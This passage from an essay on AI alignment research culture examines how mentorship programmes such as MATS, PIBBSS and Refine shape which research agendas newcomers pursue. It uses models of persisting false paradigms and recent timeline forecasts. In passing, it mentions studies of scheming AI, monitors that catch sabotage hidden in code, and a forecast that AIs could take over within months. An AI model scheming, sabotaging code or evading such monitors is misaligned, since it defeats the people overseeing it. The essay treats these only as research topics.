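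A more reliable finding is that groups do better when their members hold different opinions for a while before agreeing. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their habits can all help for this reason. But the group has to agree eventually, and in related simulations, groups of very stubborn researchers with few contacts often failed to do so within 10,000 rounds. A lineage that ignores other researchers' results and trains its fellows to be stubborn could cause the same failure.

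Mentors can preserve a variety of agendas while letting fellows on an unpopular one read all the discouraging results, as long as someone will pay those fellows to run a few more experiments before they give up.

### How favouring like-minded juniors can keep a mistake alive

Lineages are more dangerous when senior researchers also decide who may join the profession. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a science with two schools of thought, one of which describes the world better, although nobody knows which. Senior scientists train juniors in their own school, and nobody changes sides. A randomly chosen senior scientist then decides whether each junior gets a permanent post.

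The decision depends partly on the quality of the junior's work, which tends to be higher in the better school. It also depends on a bias towards people from the evaluator's own school. Three numbers describe the process:

- α is the chance that an unbiased evaluator rejects a junior from the better school.
- β is the chance that an unbiased evaluator accepts a junior from the worse school, so 1 − β is the science's power to reject followers of a mistaken school.
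- ε is the strength of the bias, which is the same in both schools.

Evaluators reject better-school juniors with probability (1 − ε)α if the juniors are from the evaluators' own school and (1 + ε)α otherwise. They accept worse-school juniors with probability (1 + ε)β if the juniors are from their own school and (1 − ε)β otherwise.

Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. Without bias, 60% of the better school's juniors would get posts, compared with 50% of the worse school's, so the better school would eventually take over. With bias, the outcome depends on who does the judging:

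| Senior scientists in the better school | Its juniors who get posts | The worse school's juniors who get posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| 22% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 54.0% |

If the better school starts with 30% of the senior posts, it grows until it has nearly all of them. If it starts with 10%, most of its juniors face a hostile evaluator, so it shrinks and eventually dies out. The dividing line is at

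σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β) × ε)],

which is about 22% here. In the model, waiting longer would never rescue a school that starts below this line.

If better tests led unbiased evaluators to reject 70% of the worse school's juniors instead of 50%, the better school would win from any starting point. If the better school had a 10% share, raising that rejection rate to 54% would be enough to reverse its decline.

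Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate this with astronomy. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, but he won few converts for almost a century. Belief in the theory spread rapidly only after Galileo, from 1609, used telescopes to make observations that were hard to explain with the old theory.

A good test does little if a profession doesn't use it to decide whom to promote. In 1961 the surgeon Crile published statistics from a Cleveland clinic showing that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than much milder surgery. Seven years later, surgeons still chose the radical operation 86% of the time. They admitted trainees to the profession for performing it well, regardless of the evidence about its benefits.

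Alignment differs from this model in two important ways. Its researchers do change their minds, as Nanda and his team did about full reverse-engineering, so evidence can help the better school before a new generation arrives. Mentors at MATS also mostly choose fellows for their own streams, so applicants to an unpopular agenda don't usually face an evaluator from a rival one.

This second difference could protect good minority agendas. If each school in the example evaluated only its own juniors, 68% of the better school's juniors would get posts, compared with 60% of the worse school's. The better school would then grow faster even if it started with only 1% of the posts. Separate streams can therefore guard against the trap even when every mentor favours people who agree with them.

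However, the trap can reappear wherever outsiders decide, as when MATS's advisors score a prospective mentor who works outside their own field. Company hiring teams and grantmakers have a similar role later. Supporters of small agendas have more reason to worry about these decisions than about how individual mentors choose fellows.

### How weak alignment's tests are

Some tests in alignment are strong. For example, a team can find out within days whether a monitor catches sabotage that other researchers have hidden in code. Practical tests also helped persuade Nanda's team to change direction. An agenda that faces tests like these is unlikely to survive for decades on loyalty alone.

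The agendas are divided over whether a method would still work on an AI far more capable than people. The tests are much weaker on this question because no such AI exists to try the method on. Nate Soares, who thinks humanity's prospects for alignment are dim without a mature science of artificial minds, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that current progress doesn't require much understanding of how these systems work. If he is right, researchers can keep passing the tests they have without learning which agenda is best.

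Outsiders have also accused the field of judging its evidence too generously. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming AI to studies from about 50 years ago that claimed apes had learned language. It warns that a close-knit group of authors who already fear rogue AI may over-interpret what they see. A small group that shares assumptions can make this mistake without being dishonest, and a fellow who learned the subject from that group may not notice. But the paper calls for stricter methods and doesn't dismiss the danger of rogue AI.

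Companies can weaken tests by scrutinizing inconvenient results more than convenient ones. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Fast publication on forums and preprint servers also leaves much of the checking to people who already know the authors.

Alignment is therefore at some risk of falling into the trap Akerlof and Michaillat describe, mainly on questions about future AI. Their threshold can't be calculated for a real agenda, because nobody has measured how often alignment's evaluators make mistakes or how strongly they favour their own side.

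### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares's best-known objection to expecting much from a larger field is that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in roughly a quarter of the time. In his experience, every newcomer with the vision to lead research goes off in a new direction, which is almost the reverse of the narrowing argument. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky's work doesn't speed up Paul Christiano's, and neither gains much from John Wentworth's or Vanessa Kosoy's.

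Soares thinks assistants and good support might double a visionary's speed. He has tried to get several research leaders to work in the same direction, and failed. In his deliberately crude example, each visionary would succeed after 30 years, so adding more of them doesn't bring the first success sooner. He regards this as a normal way for a field to develop, and worries about it only because time may be short.

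A commenter objected to the fixed 30 years. If each visionary's time to success were instead random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of a breakthrough every year, n visionaries working independently would reach the first success in an average of 30/n years, as fast as with perfect teamwork. For three visionaries, the average would be ten years.

That calculation is too hopeful if every agenda needs a minimum amount of time. Suppose each takes ten years plus a random period that averages another 20. One visionary would still need 30 years on average, but four would need 10 + 20/4 = 15 years, not 7.5. The value of adding independent researchers therefore depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

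Speed may be the wrong thing to measure, according to other replies. Most directions may lead nowhere, in which case extra people mainly raise the chance that someone picks a good one. If each direction had an independent 10% chance of working, trying ten would give a 65% chance that at least one worked. Newcomers can also learn from other people's failures without joining their projects.

One critic blamed the field's culture instead. Academic journals usually expect researchers to build on earlier work, while alignment forums can reward someone for reinventing an idea in new words. Mentors could correct this by making fellows start from existing results, as they already do to some extent in interpretability, where Nanda's software and teaching material let fellows build on shared tools. Soares's claim seems much truer of theory, the source of most of his examples.

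Another commenter agreed with Soares but described nearly the opposite problem among younger researchers. In this commenter's view, a field's founding visionaries are so compelling that they draw talented young people into their own worldviews, and these recruits at first only add details. Serious criticism, or common ground between the visionaries, takes another 20 to 30 years to appear, and the field matures after 30 to 40 years. The commenter thought alignment was 10 to 15 years old at the time.

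The two accounts are compatible if Soares is describing leaders and the commenter is describing their followers. The field would then have a variety of separate visions, each with loyal recruits, much like the divided field of four lineages, but nobody would be very good at finding the mistakes in anyone else's vision.

Alignment's history suggests that the commenter's timetable is too slow. Evan Hubinger combined ideas from Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute without waiting for a new generation, and Nanda gave up Chris Olah's central aim within a few years of working under him. Both had the advantage of working on systems they could experiment on. The timetable may be more accurate for theory, where a mistaken assumption can last much longer.

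### What short timelines change

It is now much harder to assume that the field has decades to let several lineages compete and see which succeeds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they roughly mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

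In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasters later changed their minds, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI.

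Christiano is similarly alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and that he has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. It also covers many sceptics.

If these forecasts are right, lineages have little time left to narrow the field. Sara Price went from MATS fellow to mentor in about two years. On the same schedule, someone who starts in January 2027 would first mentor in 2029, after the predicted arrival of superhuman AI researchers. The agendas that programmes and companies support today would then matter far more than any advantage that builds up over several generations.

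Slow agendas also become less attractive. Suppose a new one needs four years to produce anything useful, and there is a 30% chance that the field has that long. Its results would have to be more than three times as valuable as those of an agenda that can certainly finish in time. Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion for a field choosing between two theories. With enough workers to give both a fair chance, he finds that dividing them is worthwhile if

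p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁,

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true, p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its remaining problems, u₁ is the value of having worked on the true theory all along, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the question later. With q₁ at 55%, q₂ at 45% and p at 60%, dividing the field is worthwhile as long as u₂ is more than a sixth of u₁. Urgency makes a late answer worth less, so it favours concentrating on the theory that already looks best.

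Even so, a short deadline can be a reason to pursue more agendas at once. In the version of Soares's example where breakthroughs come at random, one visionary has a 6% chance of success within two years, and ten have a 49% chance between them. But if every agenda needs at least ten years, all ten will fail. The case for variety under short timelines is therefore much stronger for projects that could work quickly than for those that need long preparation.

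The forecasts are a reason not to abandon slow agendas entirely. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast substantially in under three months, and it assumes that nobody slows AI down. A pause of the kind Christiano wants could give theorists years they wouldn't have under that forecast. Superhuman AI researchers might also do much of the slow work in far less time, but someone would still have to know which problems to give them. A funder who wanted to prepare for either possibility could put most new fellows on work that might help within two years and still pay a few mentors in each slow agenda to train successors.

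## Ways to show newcomers more agendas during training

Paying mentors in slow agendas helps only if some newcomers find out what those mentors do. A fellow who spends three months in one stream may hear a good case for its agenda but little more than rumours about the rest. Organisers can show fellows other agendas before matching them with mentors or during their research projects. They can also set up separate programmes for research that large programmes hardly teach.

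| When | What the programme adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before matching | A survey course | Weeks of study before research starts |
| Before matching | A trial period | Teaching and stipends for people who won't get a place |
| During the work | Seminars and strategy discussions | Research time |
| During the work | A research plan that states a threat model | A few days of writing |
| During the work | A second mentor | Hours of an experienced researcher's time |
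| During the work | Rotation between streams | A shallower project and a weaker paper |
| Separately | A programme for neglected agendas | New staff and funding, and results that employers may not recognise |

### Why leaving newcomers alone may not produce variety

John Wentworth, who has taught theoretical alignment research at MATS, thinks that letting newcomers follow their own ideas would fail as a remedy for any narrowing by mentors, because most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas. In 2022 he guessed that about 75% of those with a machine-learning background first suggest training one AI to help align another, for example by finding flaws in its plans. More theoretical people tend to reinvent something like Stuart Russell's assistance games, as Wentworth once did. If everybody who wants to try were funded, many would therefore pursue the same few ideas.

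Wentworth estimated that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. He thought they would get there faster by looking for holes in their own plans and arguing with people who see the problem differently. He guessed that newcomers therefore progress more slowly at organisations tied to one agenda, such as Redwood or OpenAI, than at places with a wider mix of views, such as DeepMind.

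Wentworth called these impressions tentative, and he judges progress partly by his own opinion of which ideas are good. One commenter replied that the supposedly bad ideas are reasonable research topics that newcomers mistake for complete solutions. The idea Wentworth most wanted newcomers to outgrow, leaving alignment to AI, has also become a common plan. The organisers of AFFINE, who are sceptical of it, now describe it as the default outcome. But Wentworth may still be right that newcomers' first ideas are much alike, and if so, removing mentors could make the field less varied.

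In summer 2022, Wentworth tried to speed up the development of about a dozen MATS fellows. They spent two days learning to predict how he would criticise a plan, and a third day learning to predict Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticisms. They also argued in teams, and most changed projects several times. Wentworth guessed that the programme saved the typical participant about three years. A commenter worried that too many researchers already think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth replied that one participant had correctly predicted his objections in several conversations and still disagreed with them. This is roughly what MATS means by learning a mentor's views without deferring.

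### Survey courses and trial periods

A survey course can change which stream newcomers pick only if they take it before choosing. MATS used to give incoming fellows a course called Alignment 201, but only after mentors had selected them. It dropped the course in winter 2023-24, partly for lack of time. According to Rocket and colleagues, MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate already knew as much as someone who had completed an introductory alignment course. Newcomers therefore did much of their surveying before they applied, without pay.

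Iliad runs a taught intensive that surveys technical alignment separately from its three-month fellowship for mentored research. Both are in person in London. A fellow who does both keeps the full three months for the project but has to find extra weeks for the course. If MATS put a two-week survey inside its main programme, the survey would take up a sixth of the research time.

A trial period lets newcomers try some of the work before they commit to it. In late 2023, for example, 30 trainees took part in Neel Nanda's five-week online phase. They spent the first three weeks attending lectures, reading papers, pair programming and discussing questions such as whether interpretability is useful at all. They then did a two-week research sprint, and Nanda took ten of them into the main programme. A trainee he didn't select in an earlier round said the training had helped him work out whether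 he wanted to pursue interpretability long term.

But Nanda's trial also taught interpretability to people who never joined his stream, including 14 who attended knowing they couldn't continue. A trial in one popular agenda may therefore widen that agenda's lead over others. To show newcomers more agendas, a programme would need to include at least two, perhaps with a fortnight each on interpretability and control. That would require two mentors to teach, and the stipends alone could be expensive. In Nanda's trial, 24 trainees received $4,800 each, or about $115,000 in total.

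### Seminars and strategy discussions

MATS's teaching in 2023 was meant partly to prevent fellows from deferring too much to their mentors. Kidd describes a curriculum with three parts:

- Breadth: reading widely, collecting tools from different subjects and noticing gaps in the research.
- Depth: forming hypotheses that an experiment could test, learning the skills a project needs and knowing when to stop.
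- Epistemology: identifying the danger a project addresses and reasoning backwards from it to a useful next step.

The epistemology part included an exercise in which one person proposed a way to align an AI and another tried to break it. MATS also invited speakers who disagreed with one another. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups.

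Guest researchers gave 12 seminars in winter 2023-24. Their subjects must have varied widely, since the speakers included Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Buck Shlegeris and Lennart Heim, who works on governance. In optional surveys, fellows rated the seminars 6.8 out of 10 on average, where 1 meant that a seminar wasn't worth attending and 10 meant that it had significantly changed the fellow's research interests or priorities. In a third of the ratings, fellows said that the seminar had exceeded their expectations, and in 23% they said that it had fallen short.

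The 6.8 rating is not clear evidence that the seminars moved people towards new interests, since someone who found a talk enjoyable and useful for their existing project might well have given it a 7. The number of 10s would be more informative, and following up with the fellows who gave them would be better still. MATS also ran a few optional workshops on subjects such as research ideas and theories of change, which Rocket and colleagues judged less valuable than other parts of the programme.

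Strategy discussions addressed the choice of agenda more directly. Over seven weeks, small groups discussed questions such as how hard alignment is and how the field should prioritise its research. Fellows took part unless they opted out, and the median fellow attended four of the seven sessions. About 51% would have preferred fewer sessions, and another 6% many fewer.

Some of the reasons seem fixable. Fellows wanted stronger facilitators, and one found the discussions too basic. Another said that each session took about half a day, including the reading, and that this time became harder to spare as deadlines approached. The programme then lasted ten weeks, so seven half-days took up 7% of its working days. This fellow suggested holding more of the sessions near the start, when fellows would also have more freedom to act on what they learned.

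MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in. This avoids wasting people's time, but the fellows who are surest of their agenda are probably the least likely to come. MATS has since repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, which generally drew less engagement than the seminars. One critic attributes this to competition for extension funding. That can't be the whole explanation if about three-quarters of fellows get an extension, but fellows don't know in advance whether they will get one.

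Fellows did learn about other agendas. On a ten-point scale, they rated their breadth 1.93 points higher after the winter programme than before it, and their technical depth 1.53 points higher. A 10 for breadth meant they could discuss any major alignment organisation's agenda well enough to convince one of its researchers that they were fluent in it. These are self-ratings, and fellows may have learned as much over dinner as in organised sessions. Mentors rated the same qualities halfway through the programme, and gave breadth the lowest average of the four they assessed.

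### Research plans

MATS fellows also have to explain why their project matters in the research plans they submit midway through the program. In winter 2023-24, alumni graded these plans, giving up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the explanation of how the project would reduce the danger, and 40 for the planned work. The median fellow got 76 out of 100.

A plan like this takes little effort, and many fellows reused parts of theirs in grant applications. But by the halfway point, a fellow has good reason to defend the project they already have. PIBBSS asked for such explanations earlier in 2023, when its fellows submitted reports at the start, middle and end of the fellowship, according to *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024). Each report covered how the research was supposed to help and included a pre-mortem, in which fellows imagine that the project has failed and ask why.

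Neither format requires a fellow to consider a different agenda. A programme could ask fellows to state in their first report which other agenda addresses the same threat and what result would make them switch to it. An engineer working on control would then have to find out what interpretability researchers hope to do about sabotage, while she still had time to change her project.

### Second mentors and rotation

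A second mentor from another agenda could answer that engineer's questions in person, but this would take mentors' time. In the winter survey, 95% of mentors said taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other fellows. A second mentor who meets a fellow for half an hour a week needs much less time than a main mentor, but has less reason to give it, because the fellow isn't working on the second mentor's research.

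MATS's research managers already give fellows a second opinion, and one fellow valued having a perspective on the research other than the mentor's. However, 40% of mentors who had worked with a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience, so most managers probably couldn't make the best case for a rival agenda. Rocket and colleagues note that fellows may hide problems from a mentor who will evaluate them, and doubts about the mentor's agenda would be especially awkward to admit. Fellows can be more open with a research manager, and they should be able to be as open with a second mentor.

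Rotation would give fellows practical experience of another agenda. Several MATS fellows have switched mentors when their interests changed, but a planned rotation would include everyone. Suppose fellows in a twelve-week programme spent three weeks in each of two streams and then chose one for the remaining six. They would have nine weeks for their project instead of twelve, with a three-week gap if they returned to their first stream. Both mentors would have to teach people who might leave, and even without rotation, fewer mentors than expected found that a ten-week programme had advanced their own agenda.

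Fellows who change direction also seem to publish less. The share of fellows who considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety fell during the winter programme, though it was still above 60% at the end. It had risen during the previous summer's programme. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of "pivoting repeatedly". If so, a programme that wants its fellows to explore should tell employers and funders to expect fewer papers from those fellows.

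### Refine's search for new agendas

All these methods show fellows agendas that already exist. Adam Shimi ran Refine in 2022 at Conjecture, an alignment start-up, to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argues that people can do good conceptual work with only basic mathematics and philosophy. It says newcomers who start alone struggle because most feedback comes from asking other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any.

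Refine had five participants and didn't assign them individual mentors. Shimi reports the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Refine didn't achieve its original goal with any of the five.

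Shimi first blamed the recruiting. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who could generate ideas and tolerate the strain of independent research. Although the programme was for original thinkers, he would have started a second run with a tour of existing research and had participants attack models of alignment early on.

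Refine's participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Another person familiar with Refine thought Shimi's standard was too harsh, because even when a programme does everything right, its most common successes are variations on existing approaches. That objection seems fair, since Refine had five participants and lasted a few months. Shimi ended Refine after one cohort, partly because MATS and PIBBSS were growing and partly because he had come to doubt its goal. He thought that training people to find new agendas leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment.

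### PIBBSS and researchers from other disciplines

PIBBSS recruits the kinds of people Refine missed. Its first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and four from physics and complex systems. Assessing their own programme soon after it ended, the organisers judged that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress and that the fellowship had significantly affected 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk before.

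PIBBSS also reported that it had struggled to attract people from legal and political theory or similar subjects, and that its fellows had produced too little that others could read. Many fellows had academic careers to think about, and it suspects that this led them to aim for papers instead of quicker forum posts. A neuroscientist may need a year to publish something that an interpretability fellow could post in a month, and meanwhile alignment researchers can't criticise or use it.

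The 2023 cohort went better, according to Nora and Dusan, who ran it. Fellows had about three years' more research experience on average. One law professor worked on how liability rules could make AI companies pay for the risks they create, and an expert on army ants studied what groups of language models might do that single ones can't. A handful of the 18 fellows had no mentor. The organisers allowed this only when they were excited about the project and confident that the fellow could work alone, and they thought it went well. This may be the easiest way to support an agenda that nobody yet teaches, but it suits experienced researchers much better than beginners.

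Bringing in outsiders doesn't guarantee new agendas. PIBBSS reports that its 2024 fellows worked more on present-day AI systems than the previous cohort had. About half of the 12 listed projects concerned language models or tools for studying them. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, found that the features sparse autoencoders pick out tend to occur together instead of independently. This result is useful, but it belongs to an agenda that MATS already teaches. PIBBSS planned to balance its research directions better.

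PIBBSS is still growing. It held a cohort in London in summer 2026 and scheduled its first winter cohort for November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town. Kosoy offered to mentor summer fellows on her learning-theoretic agenda and said exceptional ones might get a paid fellowship afterwards, if there was money. Principles of Intelligence has also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in Toronto on the mathematical foundations of AI, which would give theorists much more time than a fellowship does.

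### AI Safety Camp's projects

AI Safety Camp builds teams around projects proposed by team leads, and it covers a wider range of topics than MATS. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists projects for early 2026 that include a market for permits to train large models, detectors for bad behaviour inside AI systems, a model of how countries might agree to a pause, and a YouTube channel about losing control of AI. Each newcomer works on only one project, so the camp adds variety to the field but may not show each person more agendas.

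Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tracked 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding people with earlier experience in AI or related fields, eight had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. The assessment estimates that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers because of it, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

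The camp commissioned this assessment, and Arb's directors are alumni, though the lead investigator worked independently. The estimate also has no comparison group, and it doesn't show whether the new researchers chose unusual agendas. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, went on to work on AI control, which is no longer a neglected subject.

Breadth also makes AI Safety Camp harder to fund. A commenter on one of its funding appeals reported hearing that its scope was far too wide, and guessed that many donors would pay for research but not advocacy, or the reverse. The organisers said that earmarking stipends would be a burden and that separate fundraising could cause conflict. In early 2026 they were raising at least $126,000 for a twelfth edition, with a large donor matching some gifts. Ellen writes that they also intend to examine projects' research assumptions more rigorously when people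 apply. This might prevent some wasted effort, but reviewers could also reject ideas just because they are unfamiliar.

### A cheap randomised test

None of these programmes has shown that hearing about more agendas changes what newcomers work on later. MATS, which had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in a recent cohort, could test this by giving each fellow who agrees to take part a second mentor to meet for half an hour a week during the first six weeks. Half of these fellows, chosen at random within each stream, would get a second mentor who works on a different agenda from their main mentor, and the rest would get one who works on the same agenda. Both groups would receive equal extra attention, so a difference in their later work would more likely come from the second agenda.

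If everyone took part, this would need 360 hours of mentoring, or less than four hours per mentor. Second mentors should have no say in extensions, so that fellows can speak freely. A year later, people who didn't know the result of the draw would label each fellow's current topic. They should also record whether each fellow's original project led to a paper, because the second agenda might distract from it.

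With 60 fellows in each group, and about half of them still on their mentor's agenda, the margin of error on the difference would be around 18 percentage points. Combining three cohorts, the number MATS now runs in a year, would reduce it to about 10. Fellows in the same stream would also talk to one another, which would make the two groups more alike. Three hours of conversation is little compared with 480 hours of work, so the test might well show no effect even if a proper rotation would have a large one.

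MATS also shouldn't count every departure from a mentor's agenda as a success. If most of those who left moved to control, the field could become less varied. The labels would show where people went. In a short survey, MATS could ask all the fellows for the best argument against their own agenda, since someone who stays after hearing a good case for another agenda has still learned something.

MATS may already have data for a rougher test. One fellow from winter 2023-24 mentioned that the strategy discussion groups were random. If MATS kept the lists, it could check whether fellows who were grouped with several control researchers were more likely to work on control later. With 63 fellows, the test would probably detect only a large effect, but it wouldn't take any more of the mentors' time.
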